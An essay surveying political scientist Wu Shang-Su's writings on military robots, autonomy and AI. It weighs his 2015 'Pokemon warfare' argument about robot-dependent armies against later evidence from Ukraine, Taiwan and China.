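# Wu Shang-Su on military artificial intelligence and autonomy in weapons

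## Who Wu Shang-Su is and what he has written about AI

Wu Shang-Su, who publishes as Shang-Su Wu, is a political scientist who studies how Asian states arm themselves. He works at Rabdan Academy in Abu Dhabi and was previously a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Military artificial intelligence, meaning software that takes over tasks such as recognising objects, planning routes or ranking targets, is a side interest for him. He has written one short article on military robots under his own name. With co-authors, he has written about AI in Singapore's economy and about AI as one of several technologies that could push a conflict involving India towards nuclear war. These few, mostly brief texts bear on questions that armed forces now have to settle: how much control people keep over machines that can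 use force, what happens to an army that depends on such machines, and whether AI makes a crisis harder to contain.

Wu earned a master's degree in political science at National Taiwan University (2004–07) and a doctorate in politics and international relations at the University of New South Wales in Sydney (2008–12), according to Rabdan Academy's *شانغ-سو وو*, the Arabic version of his staff profile. He taught at Taiwan's National Defense University before joining RSIS, according to Policy Forum's *Shang-su Wu*. His first book, *The Defence Capabilities of Small States* (2016), is about Singapore and Taiwan. His second, *Military Modernisation in Southeast Asia after the Cold War* (2024), is about the weapons the region's governments acquire and keep. At Rabdan he teaches border security and transport security. He has also published more than fifteen short pieces on railways, a long-standing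 interest.

Wu studies robots as part of force structure, the mix of people, units and equipment that makes up an armed force. He asks who would operate the machines, how much training the operators would need and how an enemy would respond. He has little to say about how the software works or fails.

### The texts that treat AI

Five known texts by Wu deal with AI or with military robots.

- The Diplomat's *Pokemon Warfare* (2015), about 1,000 words, is the only one he wrote alone. The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian affairs, published it on 16 August 2015. Its subject is combat in which soldiers stay at a distance and fight through robots.
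- RSIS's *Public Policy Implications of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Singapore* (2017) is a policy report of 20 December 2017, which Wu wrote with Tan Teck Boon, an RSIS colleague who worked on national security.
- *Policy Ramifications of Industry 4.0*, by Tan and Wu (2018), is a companion article of about 1,000 words. It appeared in Global-is-Asian, an online publication of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy at the National University of Singapore.
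- The Lowy Institute's *India's military*, a short article from 2022 for an Australian think tank, is about nuclear risk. Wu's co-author was Rajesh Basrur, a specialist in nuclear politics at RSIS.
- *India's conventional strategy in a nuclear environment* (2023), again with Basrur, runs to 20 pages in the journal Defence Studies. AI shares the second half of its argument with cyber operations, missile defence and space.

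AI is hardest to separate from other technologies in the longest of these, and the one most directly about robots is a magazine piece. Together they are limited evidence of his position on military AI. Rabdan Academy's list of his publications contains more than eighty short articles and commentaries, and only two of them, the robot article and the 2018 companion piece, have robots or the new industrial technologies as their stated subject.

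Wu's *Pokemon Warfare* (2015) was published in The Diplomat. It is easy to mistake for an RSIS Commentary, one of the short analyses that the school issues in a numbered series, because Wu was in the school's Military Studies Programme at the time and RSIS put an excerpt on its website, under the heading "Media Mentions". Wu has written RSIS Commentaries on other subjects, including Taiwan's conscription, ageing weapons in Southeast Asia and high-speed rail, but Rabdan's list contains none by him on military AI. RSIS does publish on military AI, and a recent example is Dennis Phua's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026).

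The absence is only suggestive. Rabdan's list stops in 2024, and it omits the 2017 policy report and the 2022 India article even though it covers those years. Since it lacks two of the five known texts, it could also lack a sixth. The latest known text in which Wu discusses AI is the 2023 journal article.

### From remote control to autonomy

Wu's 2015 article depends on a distinction he draws in passing but never explains. He expects ground combat to become "remote controlled, or even remote monitored" as robots acquire some automatic functions, and he distinguishes both arrangements from robots that act on their own. The differences are easier to see with an imaginary example, a small tracked vehicle with a camera and a machine gun that patrols the fence of an air base at night.

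As a remote-controlled robot, it does only what a distant soldier directs. The soldier steers it along the fence by radio, watches the camera feed, and aims and fires the gun after seeing someone cut the wire. Each robot needs roughly one soldier, and the patrol ends if an enemy jams the radio link.

A remote-monitored robot performs some of these functions itself. It drives the route, steers around obstacles and sends an alert when the camera picks up a moving figure, while the soldier watches, perhaps over several robots at once, and can step in. The gun might stay locked until the soldier approves a shot, or the robot might open fire ten seconds after the alert unless the soldier cancels. Wu does not specify which functions he has in mind, so his phrase fits either arrangement. The difference is large for human control, a person's practical ability to decide on, supervise or stop a machine's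 use of force. If the soldier needs fifteen seconds to tell a saboteur from a farmer, the locked gun only delays the shot, but the robot with the ten-second rule fires before the soldier knows whether to cancel, even though it is still "monitored" in the ordinary sense of the word.

If an officer switches the robot on at dusk and walks away, and it then selects and attacks targets without further human action, it is an autonomous weapon. Jamming the radio no longer stops it, though fooling its camera might. Somebody still chose what counts as an intruder, and the officer chose the place and the hour, but nobody decides whether to attack the particular person at the fence.

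Wu also mentions a further step, robots that are "fully automated and commanded by an artificial intelligence". In the example, AI would then also do the officer's work of deciding that the fence needs a guard tonight and how many robots to send. Wu raises this as the only condition under which machines could take human resolve out of war altogether, and he neither predicts nor recommends it. His "middle way" is remote control and remote monitoring, which he thinks would ease the popular worry that autonomous robots lower the threshold for force, meaning how much provocation or expected harm it takes before leaders choose violence.

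A weapon can have AI or autonomy without the other. The remote-controlled patrol robot could carry AI software that outlines people on the soldier's screen and ranks them by likely threat, while the soldier still fired every shot. A gun wired to a simple motion sensor attacks whatever moves, with no AI involved. Wu's article, in which the words "artificial intelligence" occur twice, once in the name of a conference, is mainly about distance between soldiers and fighting, and only secondarily about machine intelligence.

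### The 2017 policy report and its companion article

Two years later, Wu turned to AI in a civilian setting. His 2017 report with Tan is about the Fourth Industrial Revolution, or Industry 4.0, a popular name for the convergence of AI, autonomous vehicles and the Internet of Things (everyday devices with an internet connection). In the executive summary, they write that these technologies could transform the world for the better but will also bring great uncertainty. They argue that Singapore faces difficult challenges because it is small, but that a small country can also move fast, and that the government will need a larger role if Singapore is to get the full benefit. They expect social, economic, political and security repercussions. The summary does not mention AI or the armed forces by name.

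The companion article, which is more concrete, has two dates. RSIS dates it to 30 January 2018, and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2018) dates it to 1 August 2018. January is almost certainly right. Tan and Wu write that their policy report came out "last month", which fits the report's date of 20 December, and they describe Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that became public in January 2018, as recent discoveries. RSIS's record also has an older web address for the article, so the August date may be when the article moved to a new site.

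On balance, Tan and Wu expect Singapore to do well. They think AI-enabled robotics will one day more than make up for the country's persistent shortage of workers. Automation is a greater threat to economies that depend on cheap labour. They also expected one in five Singaporeans to be 65 or older by around 2025. Robots could help older people who want to keep working, and connected devices could provide diagnosis and care at home for those who want to retire there. Shared self-driving cars could cut the number of vehicles by two-thirds and free land for parks and housing. As evidence that such cars are safe, they cite Google's record of 14 minor accidents in nearly two million miles. That record is encouraging, but it covers far too few miles to show how often rare, fatal crashes would happen.

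They call the robots that will fill Singapore's vacancies "super-intelligent" and credit them with human cognition. A robot that lifts patients or moves pallets needs neither, and a machine that had either would raise questions well beyond the labour market. The case for automation in a country short of workers does not depend on the robots being super-intelligent.

The article then discusses three harms that Tan and Wu believe have already begun. Manufacturers build many connected devices without security in mind, so intruders can break into them easily and may then reach core networks and servers. At worst, they might seize control of critical infrastructure that operators run over the internet. The Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities affected millions of computers, and Tan and Wu expect worse when billions of connected devices are online. Their argument rests on the number and weakness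 of a network's entry points and does not involve AI.

Their second concern is the spread of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, to all kinds of states, groups and individuals. (The later India article uses "dual-use" for command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.) The examples are the Islamic State's use of encrypted messaging apps for communication and recruitment, criminals in Britain who flew drugs into prisons by drone, and firearms made with cheap 3D printers. All three show that capable tools spread quickly beyond governments, but none involves an AI system that selects targets or makes decisions, so they don't show how quickly military AI would spread.

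The remaining harm comes instead from concentrated control. Some technologies reach everybody, but a handful of Silicon Valley companies largely control AI, and when Tan and Wu wrote, the world's four most valuable companies were all important in AI research. They ask what such firms might become if they built something that surpassed human intellect, and in the same passage they describe AI as "potentially an existential threat to mankind". They don't explain how AI could destroy humanity, estimate how likely this is, or propose any measure against it. They use the phrase as a reason to worry about who owns the technology, and it would be a mistake to attribute a theory of AI risk to Wu on the strength of it.

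Much of this material is older than the collaboration, which is a further reason for care. Writing alone in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence-enabled Technologies* (2016), Tan had already raised Singapore's labour shortage, proposed robots for elderly care and complained that so few people understood or controlled so powerful a technology. He had also taken a calmer view of extinction. He observed that AlphaGo, the Google system that beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol in 2016, had no idea that it had won, and argued that AI would not see humans as competitors until it became aware of itself. This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because a machine could do great damage in pursuit of a badly chosen goal without any self-awareness. Tan qualified his view with "for now", and the joint statement in 2018 used "potentially", so the two are strictly compatible. Two months before that 2016 commentary,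 Tan (2016) had argued that businesses have no real incentive to deal with the disruption and that the state must therefore stay at the centre, which is close to the joint report's call for a larger government role. Nobody outside the partnership can tell which sentences of the joint texts are Wu's, so the fair course is to credit both men with the joint claims and nothing beyond them.

Tan and Wu's recommendations are for civil government. They want the state to stay nimble enough to change course quickly after a mistake, and to study the technology with businesses and universities before drawing up a comprehensive strategy for its harms. They caution that a nimble government usually has looser, more decentralised decision-making, and that good governance may suffer as a result. They leave open how to balance the two.

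Some of this concerns national security, in the sense of terrorism, crime and attacks on infrastructure, but none of it concerns the armed forces. The companion article does not extend the labour argument to soldiers, although a country short of workers is likely to be short of soldiers too, and Wu has written at length about conscription in Taiwan. In the article, robots make up for missing workers and help older people stay in work. The source for Wu's views on how robots would affect soldiers is the 2015 article.

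## Wu's 2015 argument about soldiers who fight through robots

Wu's article in The Diplomat takes its title from a Japanese cartoon in which the human characters mostly keep out of danger and send their "pocket monsters" to fight. He thought armies might come to fight in much the same way, which he called "Pokemon warfare". By 2015, drones and long-range weapons had already moved some people out of danger, but only in certain aviation units, and most theatres still needed troops on the ground. Pokemon warfare would extend this protection to infantry.

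### What an army gains

The obvious gain is that fewer soldiers die. Wu also expects soldiers to fight better, because operators who are not under fire can stay calm and are less affected by heat and fatigue. He cites no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with his later prediction that enemies will target the operators, who would then have reason to be afraid.

If a soldier's main job is to operate or watch a robot, the army can also relax its physical and psychological standards and recruit from a wider pool. Wu thinks experience with drones shows that novices may even be preferable to veterans. The army could then cut much of its ground training, which is expensive.

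Wu expects these attractions to prevail. Officers may object to relying so heavily on machines, but political leaders have to worry about recruitment, training costs and a public with little tolerance for casualties. He calls the trend seemingly "unstoppable", so his article is best read as advice to planners who will get robots even if they don't want them.

### What it loses

Wu's main concern is what happens when an army that fights through robots runs out of them. Soldiers with swords and spears could fight until their will or their strength gave out. Soldiers in the gunpowder era also needed firearms and ammunition, but an infantryman without cartridges still had a bayonet or a shovel. An army that relies on robots may have no such fallback. Its soldiers are used to fighting from a distance and may be reluctant to fight in person. Having joined under lower standards, they may also be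 unfit for it, and commanders who know this may not dare to send them. Losing the robots could then end effective fighting even though the army still has nearly all its people.

An army that no longer requires recruits to be able to fight on foot can draw on more people, and it saves money by not teaching them how, but the same decision leaves it with soldiers who can't fight on without their robots. It could keep a reserve of ordinary infantry, but that would use up part of the savings, and Wu doesn't discuss how large the reserve would need to be. He also doesn't consider that other soldiers and sailors have long depended on machines. Navies, for example, accept that the crew of a sunken warship doesn't go on fighting. His point is strongest for infantry, because an army expects them to hold ground when everything else has failed.

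Enemies would also adapt. A weak enemy, such as an insurgent group, gains little from ambushing robots, since wrecked machines put little pressure on the government that sent them. Wu expects such enemies to turn to terrorism, assassination and other attacks on soldiers and civilians. Fighters who meet a robot may do better to pretend to be innocent than to shoot at it. An enemy with a modern army can use electronic countermeasures, cyber-attacks or purpose-built anti-robot weapons, and Wu thinks it would aim mainly to leave the operators helpless and only secondarily to destroy the robots. It can also fire long-range missiles at the operators, far from any conventional battlefield.

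Both predictions rest on an idea from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist who described war as a clash of wills, in which each side uses force to make the other give in. On this view, battles matter because they affect people who can decide to stop fighting. A robot has no will to break, so a sensible enemy targets the people who do. Wu therefore thinks robots are unlikely to take on all the dangers of combat while people still take part in the decisions. He adds that depending too much on robots could erode the will of the army that owns them.

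Wu closes with the example of Vietnam, warning that an army with advanced robots might lose to a much weaker enemy, as the United States did despite vastly superior air and sea power. The comparison supports the general point that better equipment doesn't settle a contest of wills, but it fits robots imperfectly. Some 58,000 American deaths did much to turn the public against that war, and robots would prevent such losses. A government with a robot army might have stayed in Vietnam longer. It might still have lost, and Wu claims only that such a defeat is "not unimaginable".

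The one exception he allows, for fully automated robots commanded by an AI, seems too generous by his own reasoning. The enemy would have no operators to kill and no field commander to demoralise, but this would at most remove the soldiers' will as a factor. A government and a population could still tire of the war, and insurgents who bomb civilians because ambushing robots is pointless would have as much reason to do so as before.

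### Human control and the threshold for force

Wu sees another benefit in human control, which is that it eases the worry about robots lowering the threshold for force. He gives this claim one sentence, and it is the weakest step in the article. Wu calls the worry "a concern again raised" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter on autonomous weapons there on 28 July 2015, less than three weeks before Wu's article appeared. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories, along with over 11,000 other people. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed the letter and listed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among its signatories.

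The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It mainly warns of an arms race. Such weapons need no costly or rare materials, so once a major power pushes ahead, every significant military could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would get them soon afterwards. As an example of arguments that other people had already made, the letter says that replacing soldiers with machines is good because it reduces the owner's casualties but bad because it thereby lowers "the threshold for going to battle". It doesn't mention this threshold anywhere else.

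That sentence poses a problem for Wu's middle way. The signatories' definition of autonomous weapons excludes remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions, so the ban would not cover Wu's remote-controlled robots, although it might cover a remote-monitored robot that fires unless a soldier cancels. But on this argument, the threshold falls because machines replace soldiers, which they do whether or not a distant soldier pulls the trigger. A prime minister deciding whether to send robots across a border will think about how many of the country's own soldiers might die, and the expected number is low in either case.

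Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) develop the objection at length in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. Even then, they argue, fewer deaths on the attacking side make it politically easier to start a war. This means less protest at home over wars of aggression against weak opponents. It also means more low-intensity clashes between well-matched powers, and any of these clashes could escalate. The effect grows as the weapons improve. Their most important point for Wu is that strict human control doesn't remove the effect, so long as the weapons are critical to warfare and replace people on the battlefield. They recommend keeping a meaningful human presence alongside the machines, which Pokemon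 warfare eliminates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise attributes the political barrier to war to the human losses that come with sending soldiers.

This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and the evidence is mixed. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites research in which American presidents, national security officials and the public were more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. However, *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) casts doubt on the finding about the public. People who hear that a government is using drones may picture a different conflict than if they hear it is using ground troops, perhaps one that would be especially dangerous for troops. In three survey experiments, the researchers removed this difference by leading people to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for the attack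 was then the same for drones and ground troops. This weakens the claim that voters favour force more when their own soldiers are safe. It is weaker evidence about leaders, who may fear casualties for reasons that a survey of the public doesn't capture.

The best reply on Wu's behalf is that, although robots make it easier to start using force, they do not make large wars more likely. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran wargames in which national security professionals had to decide how to respond after an American military aircraft was shot down. He randomly varied whether anyone was on board and kept the rest of the scenario the same. According to *The Remote Revolution*, Vercesi's (2026) report of a talk Lin-Greenberg gave at Boston University, no team that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

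Real incidents have gone the same way. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it, but when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it. Lin-Greenberg argues that the loss of a machine provokes less anger and gives leaders less reason to weaken the enemy. But he accepts the other half of the objection. In *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he told MIT News that countries are widening the range of situations in which their leaders will use force. This evidence suggests that remote warfare leads to more clashes, but that most of them are small.

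Wu's predictions weaken this reply, because the restraint depends on the attack harming nobody on one's own side. Wu expects capable enemies to fire missiles at operators and weak ones to attack soldiers and civilians. Either would cause the kind of deaths that led the wargame teams to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg's cases also involve aircraft in crises short of war, while Wu writes about ground combat.

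A defender of Wu could instead argue that leaders who foresaw such attacks would no longer think of robot wars as low-risk. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect terrorism and assassination to give weak states a way to deter robot-heavy armies. But the political leaders Wu describes adopt robots over their officers' objections because they want fewer casualties and easier recruitment, and they would probably give little weight to a bombing that might come years later. Human control addresses the narrower worry that a machine will start shooting without a human decision, but it does little about leaders who find it easier to send machines than soldiers.

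### An incentive to automate

Wu does not make the following argument, but it can be inferred from his account of how a strong enemy would fight. If the operators and the radio link are the weak points of a robot army, that army has a reason to build robots that need them less, since a robot that can finish its task alone does not depend on the link. The army could also try better radios, or hide the operators and keep them moving, but there would still be a person and a link for the enemy to find. Moving the operators closer makes the link harder to jam, but it puts them back in the danger they were supposed to avoid.

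Other writers have noticed the same pressure but disagree about whether to welcome it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prefer a ban on weapons that make lethal decisions without direct human involvement, but they acknowledge that jamming and underwater warfare inherently favour machines that work without a person. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks is more favourable to such weapons and calls them "increasingly critical" as American forces prepare for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes how some drones already keep going after they lose contact with the pilot.

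Other considerations can still outweigh an incentive to automate. A robot without an operator is easier to fool, and automation does nothing to protect civilians from terrorism. An army can also automate only some functions, and which ones it chooses matters a great deal when a robot loses its link to its operator.

### A platoon that loses its link

Imagine a platoon of twelve armed, tracked robots holding a crossroads, operated by six soldiers in a cellar ten kilometres to the rear. The enemy jams the radio link, and enemy infantry 800 metres away start walking towards the crossroads, about ten minutes away. Nobody can give the robots orders, so they will follow whatever rule the designers and the commander chose beforehand.

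If the rule is to stop, the robots lock their guns until the signal returns. They won't shoot anybody by mistake, but they won't hold the crossroads either, and the enemy may capture twelve intact machines. Effective fighting has then ended, much as Wu feared, even though no robots were lost in combat.

If the rule is to return, the robots have to find their own way back, perhaps without satellite navigation, which the enemy can also jam. They need autonomy to drive but not to shoot. The army gives up the crossroads and may save its machines. But the enemy can guess the route and mine it, and a robot that cannot fire back is an easy target along the way.

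A rule that lets the robots continue could allow them to attack only targets that a person had already chosen, or it could allow them to choose their own. Suppose an operator had marked two armoured vehicles before the jamming began. Under the first version, the robots could keep attacking those two vehicles, although a robot might lose sight of one behind a barn and then mistake another vehicle for it. They couldn't attack the approaching infantry, whom nobody had marked. To stop the infantry, the robots would have to select targets themselves, which would make them autonomous weapons. They would also have to tell attackers from farmers and from soldiers trying to surrender, without being able to ask a person.

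American policy has treated this distinction as important. In a 2012 directive, the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be unable to select and attack new targets by themselves after losing communications. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced that directive, doesn't repeat the requirement in its rule for such weapons, but it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If any system cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, the 2023 directive also requires it to end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

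The platoon cannot get any input, so a robot that has reached its limits must stop. A robot still within its limits could lawfully continue under the directive if senior officials had approved it as an autonomous weapon. War on the Rocks points out that the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright. Just Security reports that in 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

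The rule a commander prefers will depend a good deal on who else is nearby. A commander with a company of trained infantry a kilometre behind the crossroads can let the robots stop and send people forward. If the army has cut its infantry and recruited operators who cannot fight on foot, stopping means losing the position whenever the enemy brings up a jammer. An army that depends more on its robots in the way Wu describes will therefore find it harder to keep them under the human control he recommends.

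## What later wars and Asian armed forces show

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of what Wu expected in 2015, because both sides have modern armies and use robots in enormous numbers. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, Molloy reports that Ukraine's forces went from using about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers, drone manufacturers and Australian officials. They know the subject first-hand, but all are anonymous and some make drones for a living. The war is also an imperfect match for Wu's article because he wrote mainly about ground robots, while most of the robots in Ukraine fly.

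### Operators as targets

Wu expected a capable enemy to target the operators, and he was right. Molloy calls the drone operator "Target #1" and the most valuable asset on the battlefield. The mobile groups that fly small attack drones wait 10 to 20 kilometres behind the front line and move forward for missions. The enemy can locate their antennas by the radio signals they emit, so crews keep the antenna away from the pilot and the pilot away from the commander. Molloy compares drone operators with the radio operators of the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, whom enemies also singled out. One interviewee described increasingly deliberate strikes on the ground stations that control the drones.

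The same evidence counts against Wu's claim that operators will fight calmly because nobody is shooting at them. The interviewee who described the strikes on ground stations also thought drones had caused the most disruption between 5 and 15 kilometres behind the front, roughly where many operators work.

Wu made the prediction because a robot has no will to break, but a more ordinary reason explains the attacks at least as well: Ukraine, having made about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, can replace a lost drone far more easily than it can replace a good pilot. Killing a pilot also prevents every later flight that pilot would have made.

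Ukraine is trying to move some drone operators away from the front. In April 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced wider use of remote control for interceptors, the drones that destroy other drones in the air, whose operators can work from Kyiv, Lviv or another country. If attack drones are also controlled from that far away, hunting for operators near the front will matter less, and the long-range missiles that Wu expected enemies to fire at distant operators will matter more. No casualty count by job shows whether drone operators currently die more often than infantry.

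### Jamming and the last stage of flight

Wu's expectation about electronic countermeasures is about half right. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by watching its camera feed through goggles, so the drone needs one radio link for commands and another for video. A jammer blocks these links with radio noise, and the drone crashes or drifts off. Jamming has stopped many drones, but their operators have soon adapted.

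One response to jamming was to change frequency. In 2023 most control links used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands. By 2025 they were spread from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and according to Molloy neither side had enough jammers at the front to cover the whole range. Pilots also replaced analogue video, which anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch, with digital links that hop between frequencies.

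Another answer to jamming was to do without radio. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented Russian drones that trailed a hair-thin glass fibre. The pilot sent commands and received video through the fibre, which jammers cannot affect. Ukrainian forces had copied the idea within a week, although one manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built such a drone in 2022 and found the fibre too expensive. By January 2026 these drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres. But the spool is heavy and the fibre catches on trees. The drones had to fly so slowly in the woods of Russia's Kursk region that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns.

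The third answer was to let the drone guide itself in the last stage of flight. Jamming is often worst near the target, which the jammers are there to protect, and a drone that dives low can also lose its signal behind a hill or a building. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video and marks it. Software on the drone records what the vehicle looks like, finds it in each new frame and steers to keep it in the center. If the drone then loses its signal, it still flies into the vehicle.

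This is a narrow kind of AI-enabled targeting. The software follows one object and does not help decide whether it is worth attacking. It can fail when smoke hides the object or when a similar vehicle drives alongside. Other software can recognise types of object, such as tanks or trucks, and point them out to the pilot, who has less searching to do but still chooses what to attack.

In the example of the imaginary platoon at the crossroads, this matches the rule that lets robots continue only against targets a person has already marked. Most accounts in Molloy's study fit that rule. One interviewee said that drones would not choose and engage targets by themselves, and pointed to "pretty substantial legal barriers". A member of a brigade that flies interceptors said that manufacturers were all working towards fully autonomous ones but were "not there yet". Some weapons are already more automated.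 Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, can search with or without an operator. A version of Ukraine's Sea Baby naval drone has a machine gun that finds and recognises targets automatically. Neither feature determines whether a person approves the attack.

The glass fibre weakens the argument that jamming gives armies an incentive to automate, because it is immune to jamming and keeps a person in control until impact. But it makes the weapon heavier and slower, and it works only over a few tens of kilometres. Beyond that distance, or in thick woods, the incentive to automate remains.

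### Infantry, recruits and training

Robots have not replaced infantry in Ukraine. A drone can destroy a position but can't occupy it, and one interviewee told Molloy that the soldier on the ground is still the decisive element. Attackers now advance in groups of three to ten, often at night, on foot or on motorcycles, because drones find and destroy anything larger. Some defenders stay in the same position for 90 to 120 days because relieving them has become so dangerous.

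Ground robots, the machines closest to those Wu had in mind, mostly carry ammunition, food and water forward and the wounded back, and they struggle to manoeuvre in mud and in towns. Drones seem to have taken over more of the artillery's work than the infantry's, although it is hard to say how much. Molloy writes in one place that drones cause about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and in another that artillery still causes the majority, but the two claims can't both be true of the same period.

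Wu did better on recruitment. He remarked that novices may be preferable to veterans, and Ukraine's practice is close to this. In RSIS's *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025), Michael Raska, who studies military change at Wu's old school, reports that Ukraine's leading drone units recruit gamers, software developers and other civilians who are good with technology. Robert Brovdi, who commands the best known of these units, used to trade grain. Raska writes that Brovdi's units make up less than two per cent of Ukraine's forces but accounted for more than a third of confirmed Russian casualties in the months before the paper.

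The savings on training are less certain. A single drone attack on a trench can require a pilot, a driver, an antenna technician, a specialist who prepares the warheads and a commander, as well as separate groups that fly reconnaissance drones and relay the signal. Interceptor pilots also have to learn to work with a radar crew. Ukraine has created new military specialties for this work and a separate branch of the armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces. An army might save on infantry training and spend the money on drone training instead. There is also little sign of the lower physical standards Wu predicted. Crews who have to carry equipment, hide from thermal cameras and leave quickly need to be reasonably fit.

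Singapore has added drones to its soldiers' training without training them primarily as operators. Defence Minister Chan Chun Sing announced that from July 2025 every recruit in Basic Military Training would learn to fly drones and to counter them. Wu had expected armies to waive or scale back ground training as robots spread. Singapore's recruits instead learn about drones within the ordinary course, and countering drones is a skill for soldiers who expect to be on the battlefield. The armed forces have also set up a group called Drone Acceleration and Rapid Equipping to bring commercial drones into use faster.

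Raska supports the training but doubts that it will make a decisive difference. He wants specialised units in which engineers and programmers work beside the operators and change equipment and tactics as they go, and he thinks regular infantry should experiment in the same way. This bears on Wu's argument about manpower, because Singapore is short of people, and engineers and programmers are among those civilian employers most want. Drones may let an army risk more machines and fewer soldiers, but it won't necessarily need fewer soldiers, or less capable ones.

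### When the robots run out

There is the least evidence on the expectation that mattered most to Wu, that an army dependent on robots will stop fighting effectively when it loses them.

In November 2025, dense fog let Russian forces attack Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine, with a column of vehicles that Ukrainian drones would normally have destroyed. The fog hid the column from the air for several days, so Ukraine lost much of the use of its drones and pilots, though it still had both. Losing supplies can have a similar effect. One of Molloy's interviewees said that units whose supplies fail soon lose their constant view of the battlefield, their early warning and their defence against enemy drones, and that the damage spreads to everything else they do, "often within hours".

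These cases support Wu's general point that dependence on robots creates a new way to lose combat power, but not his explanation, which was about the will and fitness of soldiers used to fighting from a distance. Ukraine has kept a large infantry throughout, partly because it had to, so its army is not the kind Wu was worried about. His explanation hasn't been tested directly, because no army has yet replaced most of its infantry with robots and then lost the robots in a major war.

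Wu asked what soldiers would have left without their robots, but in Ukraine drones were themselves the fallback at times when artillery shells ran short. An army with several ways of fighting can lose one and carry on, as long as it has not let the others lapse.

Wu imagined an army losing its robots to enemy action on the battlefield, but an army could also lose them if a foreign supplier stopped selling parts. Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers in 2022 and more than 500 in 2025, but it still depends almost entirely on China for some magnets, motors, processors and other electronics. Taiwan would face the same risk with China as both its supplier and its enemy.

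### Unmanned forces in Taiwan and China

Taiwan has made drones central to its plans to defend itself against a much stronger neighbour. Brar (2025), in *Drones Over the Strait*, describes a drone programme led by Taiwan's military research institute and supported by American partners. Roy (2026), in *How useful are the Ukraine and Iran wars to Taiwan's defence strategy?*, reports that drone and counter-drone drills were a big part of the annual Han Kuang exercises in 2026. Roy expects the 2027 defence budget to favour drones but warns that they may be hard to adapt to local conditions.

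Money has been the main obstacle. In November 2025 President Lai Ching-te announced a special defence budget of US$40 billion, mostly for a new air defence network but with more funds for drones. The opposition parties, which control the legislature, blocked it several times, as The Strategist's *Taiwan’s drone program is far too small* (2026) recounts. The legislature passed a drones bill in late August 2026. ChinaTalk's *Can Taiwan Build Drones* reports that the bill left out the multi-year budget the government had wanted, so later funding will depend on further bargaining between the parties. This makes it hard for manufacturers to plan. According to Yip's *‘Trusted and resilient’* (2026), they have turned to exports because the home market is too small to bring costs down, but high prices and a lack of battlefield experience limit their sales.

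China has fewer difficulties of this kind. Its leaders have made AI a focus of military reform, and its armed forces can buy from the world's largest commercial drone and robotics industry. Singleton and Lazarow (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, describe the Chinese army's four-legged robotic "wolves", which come closer than any flying drone to what Wu pictured in 2015. They argue that the wolves matter less than the companies behind them. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the armed forces take robots, sensors and AI software from civilian firms, including the robot maker Unitree, and adapt them for military use. China can therefore get new equipment quickly, but how well it would perform in war is hard to judge, because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

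### Whether drones favour the weaker side

In Wu's 2015 article, the stronger army has the robots and its weaker enemy turns to terrorism and assassination. This picture is now out of date, because armed drones have spread from three countries in 2010, by Molloy's count, to more than 40 by 2024. Analysts now disagree about whether drones help the weaker side most.

The best case that drones help the weaker side comes from the Black Sea. Ukraine has no large warships, but its explosive-laden drone boats sank several Russian ones. In May 2025 Ukrainian officials said that drone boats armed with missiles had also shot down two Russian fighter jets. Reichardt (2026), in *Towards a Layered Denial Strategy*, argues that such cheap, adaptable boats disrupted Russia's blockade and could help Taiwan against an invasion, a limited quarantine or a full blockade. CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security,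 has published a similar argument that drones "invert the logic of numbers". Losing troopships would hurt China more than losing drones would hurt Taiwan, and each day of delay gives American forces more time to arrive.

An American think tank has turned this into a plan, which Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan* summarises. Long-range aerial, surface and underwater drones would attack Chinese ships far from the coast. Mines, loitering munitions and short-range drones would wear down any forces that came closer. The aim is to deter an invasion by making China's expected losses too high.

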